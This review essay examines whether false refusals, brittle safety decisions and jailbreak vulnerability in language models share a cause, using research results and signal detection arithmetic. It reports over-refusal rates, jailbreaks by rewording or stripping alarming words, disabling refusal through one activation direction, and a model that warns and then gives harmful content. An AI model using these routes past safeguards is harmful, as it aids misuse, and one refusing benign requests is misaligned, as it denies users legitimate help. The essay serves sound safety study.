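# Do false refusals, brittle safety behaviour and adversarial vulnerability have the same cause?

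## The three failures and four accounts of their cause

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests whose answers could help someone do harm. The trained models still refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. A model may refuse to tell a programmer how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a running program, because the word often appears in questions about violence. It may also answer a harmful request once the request is reworded. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, put 100 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It answered 1% of them when asked directly and 88% after simple rewording, with up to 20 tries at each request and another model as judge. Two other automatic judges gave 65% and 73% for the reworded requests.

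A false refusal occurs when a model refuses or flags a harmless request. Papers also call this over-refusal, exaggerated safety or over-defence. Missed harm occurs when a model answers a request it should have refused, or fails to flag it. A model is brittle if its safety decision flips when the wording, format or random sampling changes but the meaning does not, with no attacker involved. Detecting brittleness requires comparing two versions of a request. Adversarial fragility is failure on inputs that someone has searched for or designed to cause it. A jailbreak is one such input, designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer. The border between brittleness and adversarial fragility depends on how hard someone tried. In the GPT-4o experiment, a single reworded attempt succeeded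 for 57% of the requests, and repeated attempts raised this to 88%.

Many companies also run a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such layered safeguards as increasingly common but says attackers still succeed at a high rate. Guard models also produce false refusals. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) traces many false refusals to superficial cues such as safety-related keywords, and notes that the resulting tension between safety and usability extends to separate jailbreak detectors.

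### How refusal is trained

Refusal training usually starts from examples. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model until the refusal becomes its likely response. They mix in harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as a weighted sum:

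L = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α puts more emphasis on refusing. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes its own responses, a rule or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

This procedure doesn't mark which part of a request made it harmful. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user asking for help to create a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. The deception is the reason to refuse, but "can you help me" and "create a video" appear in the same training example, and the model may come to associate them with refusal too. To test this, the researchers removed the harmful content from the training requests and gave what remained to a Llama 3 model whose safety training had been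 removed. The model refused under 4% of these harmless requests before fine-tuning and 71% afterwards, even though harmless examples carried four-fifths of the weight. It still refused 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped several of the original details.

A surface cue is a feature of the text that does not settle whether a request is harmful, and a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a cue because it matched the right answer in training. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how shortcuts formed during reinforcement learning. Over roughly the first 40 steps, the reward rose fast and refusals came to depend on the chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's text. Between steps 40 and 100, that dependence shrank while false refusals kept rising, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a shift towards relying on alarming words. By then the reward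 was near its maximum and the training signal had begun to fade, so the model had little pressure to learn to weigh intent. This account is an interpretation of training curves, supported by a simplified mathematical model, and Liu and colleagues claim only a close association between the shortcuts and the failures.

Public collections of harmful requests rely heavily on alarming language. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) report that ten models complied with about 4% of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, but with about 88% when the alarming words were removed and the intent was kept. Both work for Labelbox, a data vendor with an interest in finding fault with existing data. Because AdvBench is used for testing, the result applies to training only to the extent that developers' own data share this reliance on alarming words, as Golchin and Wetter argue they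 do.

### XSTest and its first results

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gave false refusals a standard measure. It contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings or figures of speech, and others are about video games, definitions, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. All share vocabulary with unsafe questions. The test also includes 200 plainly unsafe counterparts, made with small edits such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Without these, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

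Röttger and colleagues ran three models in five set-ups and labelled the responses themselves. In the table, a system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's question.

| Model | Safe questions: refused fully / partly | Unsafe questions: refused fully / partly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% / 21.6% | 99.5% / 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% / 15.6% | 97.5% / 2.5% |
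| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% / 0.8% | 23.5% / 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% / 9.2% | 87.5% / 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% / 2% | 97.5% / 2% |

These models and figures are now out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. Llama 2 with its original prompt mistook a question about buying a can of coke for one about drugs, and it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a game. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model had become too sensitive to particular words, probably because words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe training examples. They could not verify this because the developers had not published the training data.

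The same table gives some support to other explanations. Safety instructions made Mistral refuse more safe and unsafe questions alike, as a general increase in strictness would. But GPT-4 did well on both kinds of question, and Llama 2 without its prompt refused far fewer safe questions while still fully answering none of the unsafe ones, so the models did not differ in strictness alone. The unsafe questions were blatant, however, and may have been too easy to reveal a loss of safety. Strictness also would not explain why Mistral with safety instructions declined to justify discrimination against Romani people and then justified it against disabled people. Minimal changes to a question sometimes flipped the response too, so brittleness was already visible in this first experiment.

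### Four accounts and what each predicts

The claim under test is that false refusals, brittle safety behaviour and adversarial vulnerability all occur because models decide based on surface cues when they should weigh what the user is asking for. Only one of the four competing accounts supports this claim as it stands.

The shared-shortcuts account attributes all three failures to reliance on superficial cues. Suppose a model has learned to refuse whenever a violent word appears. It will refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a process, but answer a harmful request that contains no violent words. Its decision will also change when a synonym replaces the violent word, and an attacker will soon learn which words to avoid. Changing the decision when the harm has not changed is a sensitivity error, and failing to change it when the harm has changed is an invariance error. If the account is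 right, training that weakens the model's reliance on a cue should reduce both false refusals and missed harm, at least on requests where that cue matters. A repair that fixes one but not the other would be evidence against the account.

On the one-threshold account, the model judges danger fairly well, and its errors depend on how much apparent danger it needs before it refuses. Fewer false refusals should then mean more missed harm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a pattern that partly fits this account when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included refusals of reworded harmful requests. When these refusals made up 2% of the training mix, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and false refusals on borderline requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack stopped working and false refusals reached 22%. At 30%, false refusals reached 61% with no further gain in safety.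 But the model trained on the 2% mix did better than Llama 3 8B on both measures (24% against 27% for attack success, 6% against 19% for false refusals), and moving a threshold can't improve both. Signal detection theory therefore treats discrimination (d′) separately from the threshold (the criterion, c).

The failures may also come from separate mechanisms, in which case developers could fix each one separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) offers some support for this idea. In the models tested, internal states at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template markers that follow cluster by whether the model will refuse. The two groupings do not always match, so a model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or represent it as harmless and still refuse.

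Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, similarly treat ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties. Across eight open-weight systems and eleven attacks, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, but three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They offer several possible reasons, including measurement error. Another is that a system may refuse any text that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains, and they point out that developers can train for this. Such a system would resist attacks by relying on a new surface cue, so it would also refuse harmless text that looks like a jailbreak. Anyone who claims to have repaired adversarial fragility alone therefore has to report false refusals on such text.

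The last account starts from missing information. A question about how a security weakness works suits the defender of a network as well as an intruder, and the text may not reveal which of them is asking. If so, some errors should remain however well the model reads, because refusing wrongs the defender and answering helps the intruder. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, built 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and tried them on 20 models, GPT-5.4 among them. They scored each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and gave unsafe responses zero. The ambiguous requests averaged 0.48, and most of what the models lost there, compared with the benign versions, they apparently lost by giving unsafe answers, since responses that stayed safe were almost as helpful as before. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the scoring and was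 also one of the models under test.)

Behaviour on the ambiguous requests also changed under paraphrase. We would expect this for requests close to the boundary, but a shortcut would produce the same changes, so paraphrase alone cannot decide between the two accounts. Missing information also doesn't always force an error, since models gave unsafe answers much less often when they recast an ambiguous request as a safer task and gave concrete help with that. The missing-information account also doesn't explain the can of coke example, because any human reader knows what the user wants.

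### Three senses of "same failure"

More than one of these accounts may be true, and whether they conflict depends on what "the same cause" means. In the narrowest sense, two failures have the same cause if they involve the same internal component. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction in the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) governs refusal in a range of open chat models, and that a small change to the weights can disable refusal. The paper leaves open whether the finding extends to larger and proprietary models. Where the finding holds, false refusals and missed harm presumably both involve that direction, but correct refusals do too, so the direction alone cannot explain why some decisions are wrong.

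Two failures can also result from the same kind of training defect without sharing a component. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1 models, input filters screened the requests first, blocking 78% of the direct harmful ones but only 27% of the reworded ones. The same rewording often got past the refusal training of the models behind the filters. Outsiders could not inspect the filters, but most likely both filter and model had learned from too narrow a range of wording. Better data might help both, though a developer would have to retrain each of them. The training run that Liu and colleagues traced shows a partly similar pattern within a single model. Reliance on the template faded while false refusals kept growing, so two shortcuts with a similar origin developed differently.

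The failures may also merely occur together. In the MLCommons results, the three smallest systems, with 31 billion parameters or fewer, lost about 21 percentage points of safety under attack, compared with an average of 7.57 for all eight systems. Maple and colleagues call the difference preliminary because the sample is so small. If the same three systems also refused many harmless requests, a general lack of ability could account for both failures. The scores would then correlate across models even if the failures shared no component and no defect in the safety training. In that case, a developer who fixed the false refusals would have no reason to expect any change in resistance to attack.

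## Theory: too much sensitivity and too much invariance

Researchers distinguished sensitivity errors from invariance errors in image classifiers before anyone measured false refusals in chatbots. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) formally defined both errors and argued that the usual fix for one makes the other worse. If their argument applied to refusals, a model trained to ignore rewording would become worse at detecting edits that add or remove harm.

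### Two definitions

The definitions use a classifier f, which assigns a label to each input x, and an oracle O, which gives the true label. In practice, the true label is the one people would choose, and inputs that people can't label get a separate category. The distance ‖x* − x‖ measures how far an edited input x* is from the original, and ε is the largest distance that counts as a small change. Both definitions require f to label the original input correctly.

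Sensitivity adversarial example: f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Invariance adversarial example: f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

(In the invariance case, people must also be able to label x*.) The definition of sensitivity does not include the oracle. Instead, Tramèr and colleagues assume that a change smaller than ε does not change the true label, so any change in the model's decision must be a mistake. Their trade-off comes from cases where this assumption is false.

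Neither definition depends on how x* was found. A chance misspelling and the result of a long automated search both qualify, so brittleness and adversarial fragility can both consist of sensitivity errors. This follows from the definition alone, so the two could still have different causes.

### Why no single radius prevents both errors

To make a classifier robust, developers commonly pick a radius ε and penalise the classifier whenever some change within that radius flips its decision. Suppose that an input x has the same true label as x₁, which lies at distance 5, and that the nearest input with a different true label, x₂, lies at distance 3. Training with a radius of 2 leaves x₁ unprotected, so the classifier may change its decision there, which would be a sensitivity error. A radius of 5 protects x₁ but also teaches the classifier to give x₂ the label of x, which is an invariance error.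 A radius of 4 produces the error at x₂ and still leaves x₁ unprotected.

The trouble arises when the distance between two inputs doesn't match the difference in their meaning. In one photograph from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture by the same distance as random noise that a viewer would hardly notice. Text has the same problem. Turning "How do I kill a Python process?" into "How do I kill a person?" takes two word edits, while the harmless paraphrase "Which command terminates a running Python program?" replaces almost every word. If a radius around the original question, measured in word edits, is large enough to include the paraphrase, it also includes the question about killing a person.

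Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs that share x's true label lie closer to x than any input that does not. Their Lemma 4 states that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a developer could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of its nearest example. Alignment guarantees that this label is correct. For refusal, one harmful and one harmless request would then be enough to sort all the others. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if the distance is set to 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between inputs with different labels. A developer therefore can't expect to make the problem easier by finding a perfect distance first and using it to train the classifier.

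The lemma applies only to perfect alignment. A distance that is right for most inputs could still help, but the lemma does not quantify how much. The argument also does not imply that every classifier must trade one error for the other, since a perfect classifier makes neither. The tradeoff arises when developers train for stability within a fixed radius and treat that stability as a substitute for correctness.

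### The digit experiments

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, because it was then the only vision task on which models withstood sizeable perturbations. The results are now mainly of historical interest. To make invariance examples automatically, they took a digit, searched for the closest image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the first image towards the second. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand, and 40 people then labelled the edited images. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automated edits changed the label people gave in 37% of cases and the handmade edits in 88%.

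One of the models they attacked came with a mathematical proof that it classified at least 87% of test images correctly under any change within that radius. The proof is valid, but it assumes the original label stays correct after every such change, and changes of this size often alter the digit. On the 100 automated examples, the model returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only about 60% (the paper gives 60% in its introduction and 63% in its results). It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade examples, but the researcher had made those images in order to change the digit, so this figure doesn't estimate everyday accuracy.

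Other models showed the trade-off more directly. At a radius of 0.3, an undefended model resisted none of the sensitivity attacks and gave the same label as people on 33% of the successful invariance examples. A model trained against sensitivity attacks at that radius resisted 92% of them but gave the same label as people on none of the invariance examples. The invariance comparison rests on few images, since only 21% of the automated edits at this radius changed the label that people gave. The harm also extended further beyond the training radius than the benefit did. Resistance fell from 92% at 0.3 to 7% at 0.4, but a model trained at a radius of only 0.2 was already more prone than an undefended one to invariance errors at 0.3 and above.

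### Can one defect produce both errors?

Two years earlier, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks are vulnerable because they learn to rely on too few features. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using more evidence once a few features suffice. In one experiment, the researchers added to each training digit a single pixel whose position identified the digit, then left the pixel out at test time. A standard network misclassified none of the training digits but 73.8% of the test digits. A network of a different design had a test error rate of 57.1%, which fell to 34.7% when the researchers changed the loss to penalise ignoring information about the label. When background textures identified the digit instead, the same change reduced the error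 rate from 73.7% to 60.0%.

This is a small example of the shared-shortcuts account. The network had become sensitive to one irrelevant pixel and, for the same reason, insensitive to the shape of the digit. The new loss reduced the error, which supports that reading, though a large part of the error remained.

Tramèr and colleagues also locate the source in the data, but they trace the two errors to different features. In their toy model, one feature takes the value +0.5 or −0.5 and determines the true label. Another takes the value +1 or −1 and agrees with the label perhaps 50.5% of the time in the real world. People who build datasets discard unusual cases, which might raise that agreement to 95%. A classifier that uses only the second feature scores well and withstands any change smaller than 1. But changing the first feature by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the true label, so an attacker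 can always change the true label without changing the classifier's decision. A classifier that instead maximises accuracy on the cleaned data also uses many weak features, and tiny changes to all of them can together flip its decision without changing the true label.

Cleaning the data thus makes both errors possible, through different features and in different classifiers. If refusal works similarly, both errors could originate in training data whose harmful and harmless requests differ too neatly in vocabulary, even if the errors share no component inside the model. Golchin and Wetter found that public collections of harmful requests rely on alarming words, which makes the comparison plausible. But the toy model was built to show that this can happen, and we can't use it to estimate how often it does.

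*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which one known defect causes both errors. The task is to tell whether a point lies on the inner or the outer of two spheres in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the dimensions. If a point on the outer sphere moves so that some of its length shifts into the ignored dimensions, it stays on the outer sphere but the classifier now calls it inner, which is a sensitivity error. If a point on the inner sphere is lengthened in the ignored dimensions until it reaches the outer sphere, the classifier still calls it inner, which is an invariance error.

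Both attacks produce a point on the outer sphere that the classifier labels as inner. The opposite mistake doesn't occur, because ignoring dimensions can only make a point look closer to the centre. If the outer sphere represents harmful requests and the inner sphere represents harmless ones, ignoring dimensions causes missed harm in two ways but no false refusals. Showing that sensitivity and invariance errors share a cause would therefore not show that false refusals and missed harm do.

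The same paper also gives reasons to treat the two errors separately. For a classifier that multiplies its input by a matrix, sensitivity depends on how much the matrix can stretch a change, and invariance depends on how much it can shrink or discard one. These quantities can vary independently. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no sensitivity errors but is completely open to invariance errors. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses everything can't be made to answer by rewording a request, but it also keeps refusing when an edit makes a harmful request harmless. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the failures called "adversarial examples" may come from different shortcomings of learning.

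### Training against both errors

If a poor distance measure causes the trade-off, training on examples of changes that do and don't matter might reduce it. Tramèr and colleagues tried data augmentation, rotating and shifting the digits during training to teach the model which changes are irrelevant. The resulting models agreed with people more often on invariance examples. But models that were also trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended model.

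Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a small digit classifier on both kinds of example. They had ten people label 500 automatically generated invariance examples and added these to the training data. The last two columns show how often the classifier was right on each kind of attack.

| Training | Ordinary images | Sensitivity examples | Invariance examples |
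|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Sensitivity examples only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Sensitivity examples, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on sensitivity and invariance examples together recovers more than half of what sensitivity training loses on invariance examples, but lowers the score on sensitivity examples by about ten points. It works better against both kinds of attack than training on one kind and then the other. Rauter and colleagues still describe the result as a trade-off. Their evidence is thin because it comes from one small network and 100 test images of each kind, and the scores fluctuated during training.

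The results also depended heavily on the labels. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the standard model on invariance examples that kept the label of the original image, accuracy on ordinary images fell to 7.9%, whereas it stayed at 95% when people labelled the edited images. Using the same repair for refusal would require reliable judgements of whether each edit to a request had removed the harm.

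*Training Image Derivatives* (2023) gives a condition under which the trade-off disappears. The gradient of a function points in the direction in which its output increases fastest. If the network and the true function have different gradients, an attacker can move the input in a direction that changes one output but not the other. If the gradients are equal, no such direction exists, so neither attack works. However, training a network to match the true gradients requires knowing how the true answer changes around each input, and developers have no true function for harmfulness.

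### Fickle and obstinate language models

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) studied excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance in text models. They call a model fickle if it changes its output when the meaning stays the same, and obstinate if it keeps its output when the meaning has changed. They tried to provoke fickleness by replacing words with synonyms, and obstinacy by replacing one word with an antonym. One model classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates, and was still 97.6% confident of this after they changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of the questions.

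The experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models much smaller than today's chatbots. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives attack success rates on that task, so lower is better.

| Model | Training | Antonym attack (obstinacy) | Synonym attack (fickleness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Normal | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| BERT | Random synonym swaps | 63.3% | 10.6% |
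| BERT | Balanced | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| RoBERTa | Normal | 55.9% | 30.9% |
| RoBERTa | Random synonym swaps | 67.2% | 10.0% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 33.0% | 27.5% |

Training on synonym swaps alone made both models less fickle and more obstinate, as expected from the work on digits. Balanced training adds a term to the loss that pulls the model's internal representation of a sentence towards the version with synonyms and pushes it away from the version with an antonym, until the second distance exceeds the first by a set margin. Chen and colleagues thus trained a distance that fits the meaning better than a ready-made one. Lemma 4 rules out an easy way to find a perfect distance, but this imperfect one reduced both errors compared with normal training. The balanced models were still more fickle than the models trained on synonym swaps, so part of the trade-off remained.

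The trade-off was also less regular than it looks in the table. Another method that trains only against synonym attacks reduced both errors when BERT was used to detect duplicate questions. The success rate of antonym attacks fell from 44.9% to 36.3%, and that of synonym attacks from 21.2% to 14.7%. The same method made antonym attacks slightly more successful against RoBERTa. When Chen and colleagues inserted or removed negations instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on the duplicate-question task and no significant one on the other task. They also tested toxic-comment detection, the task closest to safety, but could not study the trade-off there because adding toxic words to a comment fooled the models almost every time.

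### The same definitions applied to refusal

The definitions apply to a chatbot if the label is the decision to refuse or answer and the oracle gives the right decision. Four kinds of error follow.

| Edit to the request | Model's decision | Error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless request gains an alarming word and stays harmless | Changes from answering to refusing | Sensitivity | False refusal |
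| A harmful request becomes harmless | Stays at refusing | Invariance | False refusal |
| A harmful request gets new wording and stays harmful | Changes from refusing to answering | Sensitivity | Missed harm |
| A harmless request becomes harmful | Stays at answering | Invariance | Missed harm |

In everyday speech, both kinds of false refusal count as oversensitivity. In the technical sense, a model that still refuses when "kill a person" is changed to "kill a Python process" is too invariant. A model that complies with a harmful request because it has been reworded, as GPT-4o did in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's jailbreak, is too sensitive.

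The distinction matters for the common-cause claim because the theory describes a trade-off between too much sensitivity and too much invariance, and either can cause both false refusals and missed harm. The theory therefore doesn't imply that reducing false refusals means missing more harm. If the result for digits carried over, training a model to keep its decision when a request is reworded would prevent some jailbreaks and some refusals triggered by a stray word. But the model would more often confuse harmful and harmless requests that closely resemble each other, so it would refuse more of the harmless ones and answer more of the harmful ones. An evaluation that contained only rewordings would measure the improvements but not these new errors.

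Whether a false refusal is a sensitivity error or an invariance error depends on which prompt it is compared with. Suppose a model refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" The refusal is a sensitivity error when compared with the model's answer to "How do I stop a Python process?", and an invariance error when compared with its correct refusal of "How do I kill a person?" Jacobsen and colleagues made the general point in 2018 that, without a limit on the size of the edit, the same misclassified input can be either kind of error, depending on the starting input. Counts of the two errors in refusal experiments therefore depend partly on which comparisons the experimenters chose.

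For images, a limit on distance can keep the two types apart if it is small enough that changes within it don't alter the true label. Text has no agreed measure of distance that could do the same. Counting changed words fails, as the Python example shows. Researchers often compare two sentences' internal representations instead, but Chen, Ji and Evans point out that sentences with similar representations may not have the same meaning. Even swapping in a synonym can change what a sentence means, as when "the whole race of human kind" becomes "the whole competition of human kind". So neither a radius nor the theorem about radii has a fixed meaning for refusal. The theory still gives reason to worry that training for stability under one kind of edit can damage the response to another.

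The oracle is another weak point in the analogy. Everyone who labelled Tramèr's unmodified digits agreed on 98 of 100 images, but people agree much less about many borderline requests. The definition of an invariance error excludes inputs without a clear label, and therefore many of the ambiguous requests where it is hardest to decide whether to refuse.

### What the 2026 analysis of refusal proves

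Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for a trade-off in the structure of language models. They consider small changes to the numbers that a model converts a harmful request into. They define a refusal-escape direction as a change that moves the model from refusing towards answering without changing its internal interpretation of the request as harmful. Such a direction is close to a sensitivity error, except that the change is continuous and the model's own interpretation replaces the oracle.

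They prove that every refusal-escape direction is a sum of contributions from the model's components. Some contributions, such as those from the rescaling layers, vanish only under special conditions. The attention and feed-forward modules, which do most of the flexible computation, therefore have to cancel them. Near harmful requests, the modules must produce a particular pattern of behaviour, H, to do this. Near harmless requests, the same modules must produce another pattern, B, to keep the model's answers as intended.

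The theorem assumes that these patterns are real-analytic functions on a connected region. If two such functions agree on any small open patch, they agree on the whole region. Modules that reproduce H exactly near harmful requests therefore also reproduce H near harmless requests. If H and B differ, no setting of the model's weights can meet both requirements.

This result is weaker than the phrase "safety-utility trade-off" suggests. Chen, Liu and Cao describe the trade-off as conditional. They say they haven't proved that H and B differ in every real model, though they consider a match a very restrictive requirement. They also accept that a practical defence may only need to weaken the refusal-escape directions enough, rather than remove them all.

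That concession matters because the rigidity depends on exact agreement. Polynomials are analytic too, and a polynomial can come arbitrarily close to one target on one patch and to a different target on a separate patch. The theorem thus leaves open whether a model could get very near to both goals at once. It also gives no estimate of how many false refusals meeting the first condition would cause, since any departure from the intended behaviour on harmless requests breaks the second condition, even one that no user would notice. The theorem is consistent with a developer making jailbreaks much rarer without changing the rate of false refusals.

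### When the text does not contain the answer

A firmer limit applies to any model that sees only the text of a request, because it has no basis for treating people who send the same text differently. Suppose that 1,000 people send a chatbot an identical request and 20 of them intend harm. Refusing everyone produces 980 false refusals, and answering everyone produces 20 missed harms. If the model refuses at random with probability p, the expected numbers are 980p false refusals and 20(1 − p) missed harms, so refusing half the time gives 490 and 10. Each missed harm avoided adds 49 false refusals, so refusing everyone is the better policy only if one missed harm is more than 49 times as bad as one false refusal.

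Even a model with no sensitivity or invariance errors would make these errors, because those two kinds involve edits to a text, and these 1,000 texts are identical. In signal detection terms, discrimination (d′) on these requests is zero, so only the refusal threshold can be adjusted. Here false refusals do trade off against missed harm, which does not follow from the theory about radii. The size of the problem in practice depends on how many requests are like this, which would have to be measured.

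The limit applies only when the model has just the text to go on and must either refuse or answer in full. A safe completion avoids that all-or-nothing choice by giving help that is useful to the 980 harmless users and of little use to the 20 malicious ones. The model can also be given more information about the user. If an identity check cleared 700 of the harmless users and none of the malicious ones, the chatbot could answer those 700 and refuse the other 300. It would then wrongly refuse 280 harmless users but answer no malicious ones.

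## Comparisons between models: false refusal against missed harm

Most requests give a model more information than those 1,000 identical texts. Models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones and in how readily they refuse. The false refusal rate and the missed harm rate each reflect both differences. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates them.

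### Discrimination and threshold

Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and FA (for "false alarm") the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The theory supposes that each request has some amount of apparent danger for the model, and that the model refuses when this amount passes a threshold. The amounts for harmless requests form a bell curve. Those for harmful requests form a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. Then:

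d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(20%) is −0.84. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres, and a model with a lower c refuses more readily.

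| Hypothetical model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| Same model, stricter threshold | 99% | 44% | 2.49 | −1.08 |
| Same model, looser threshold | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Better model | 99% | 5% | 3.97 | −0.34 |

Moving the first model's threshold so that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests raises false refusals from 20% to about 44%. Moving it to cut false refusals to 5% makes the model answer one harmful request in five. The model in the last row has almost the same threshold as the first but makes fewer errors of both kinds.

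These formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. Suppose instead that the apparent danger of harmless requests is centred at 0 and that of harmful requests at 3, and that harmful requests vary twice as much. Moving the threshold from 1 to 2 then raises the calculated d′ from 2.0 to 2.5, even though the model is no better at telling the requests apart. A small difference in d′ between two settings of one model may therefore reflect only a change in threshold.

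### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of false refusals. It contains 80,000 prompts that a model should answer, a harder subset of 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts for comparison. Across 32 models from eight families, the models that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. Most of those models are no longer in use, but newer ones show a similar pattern.

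Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new prompts for *SSP-Bench* so that models could not have seen them in training. They built the harmful prompts from records of real incidents and disguised some of them, and built harmless questions with alarming phrasing from Wikipedia pages. Across the 14 models in their main results, the rank correlation between handling harmful prompts safely and refusing harmless ones is about 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The table shows six of the models. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the percentages and are approximate, partly because Deniz and colleagues counted safe answers to harmful prompts, as well as refusals, as successes.

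| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless questions refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 32.2% | 2.9 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 7.2% | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 3.2% | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Phi-4 | 86.7% | 10.8% | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 0.4% | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 3.9% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Claude 3.5 and Grok 4 distinguish harmful from harmless prompts about equally well here and differ mainly in their refusal thresholds, so one makes fewer false refusals and the other misses less harm. Claude 4.5 and Phi-4 have similar thresholds, but Claude 4.5 does better on both errors. Despite the high correlation, some differences between these models are therefore trade-offs and others are improvements.

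The formulas explain how this can happen. Rearranged, they give z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. A higher c lowers both refusal rates, while a higher d′ raises one and lowers the other. Across a group of models, it follows that:

covariance of z(H) and z(FA) = variance of c − ¼ × variance of d′

Safety and false refusal are therefore positively correlated whenever the standard deviation of c is more than half that of d′. In the SSP-Bench results, the standard deviation of c is about 0.7, and half that of d′ is about 0.25. These figures leave out Gemini 3, which refused no harmless questions and so has no finite d′. The correlation means that these models differ more in strictness than in discrimination. It would be just as high if every model distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well as the text allows.

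Deniz and colleagues instead suggest that the correlation arises because harmful and harmless prompts share so many surface features that current training cannot separate them, which is close to the shared-shortcuts account. They may be right, but they did not vary the surface features, and the correlation would look the same without any shortcut. Their method may also have strengthened the correlation, since they preferred prompts on which models disagreed, which increases the differences between models.

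When Deniz and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models, the rate of safe handling fell from 93.8% in the version with 1 billion parameters to 85.5% in the one with 27 billion, which they describe as a safety regression. On a separate set of attack prompts, they found the larger model adding an ethical warning and then giving the harmful content in full. But false refusals also fell, from 3.7% to 0.3%. On these figures, the larger model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones at least as well as the smaller model, but has a much higher threshold for treating a request as harmful. The extra missed harm is still a problem for users, but it isn't evidence that the larger model is worse at recognising harm.

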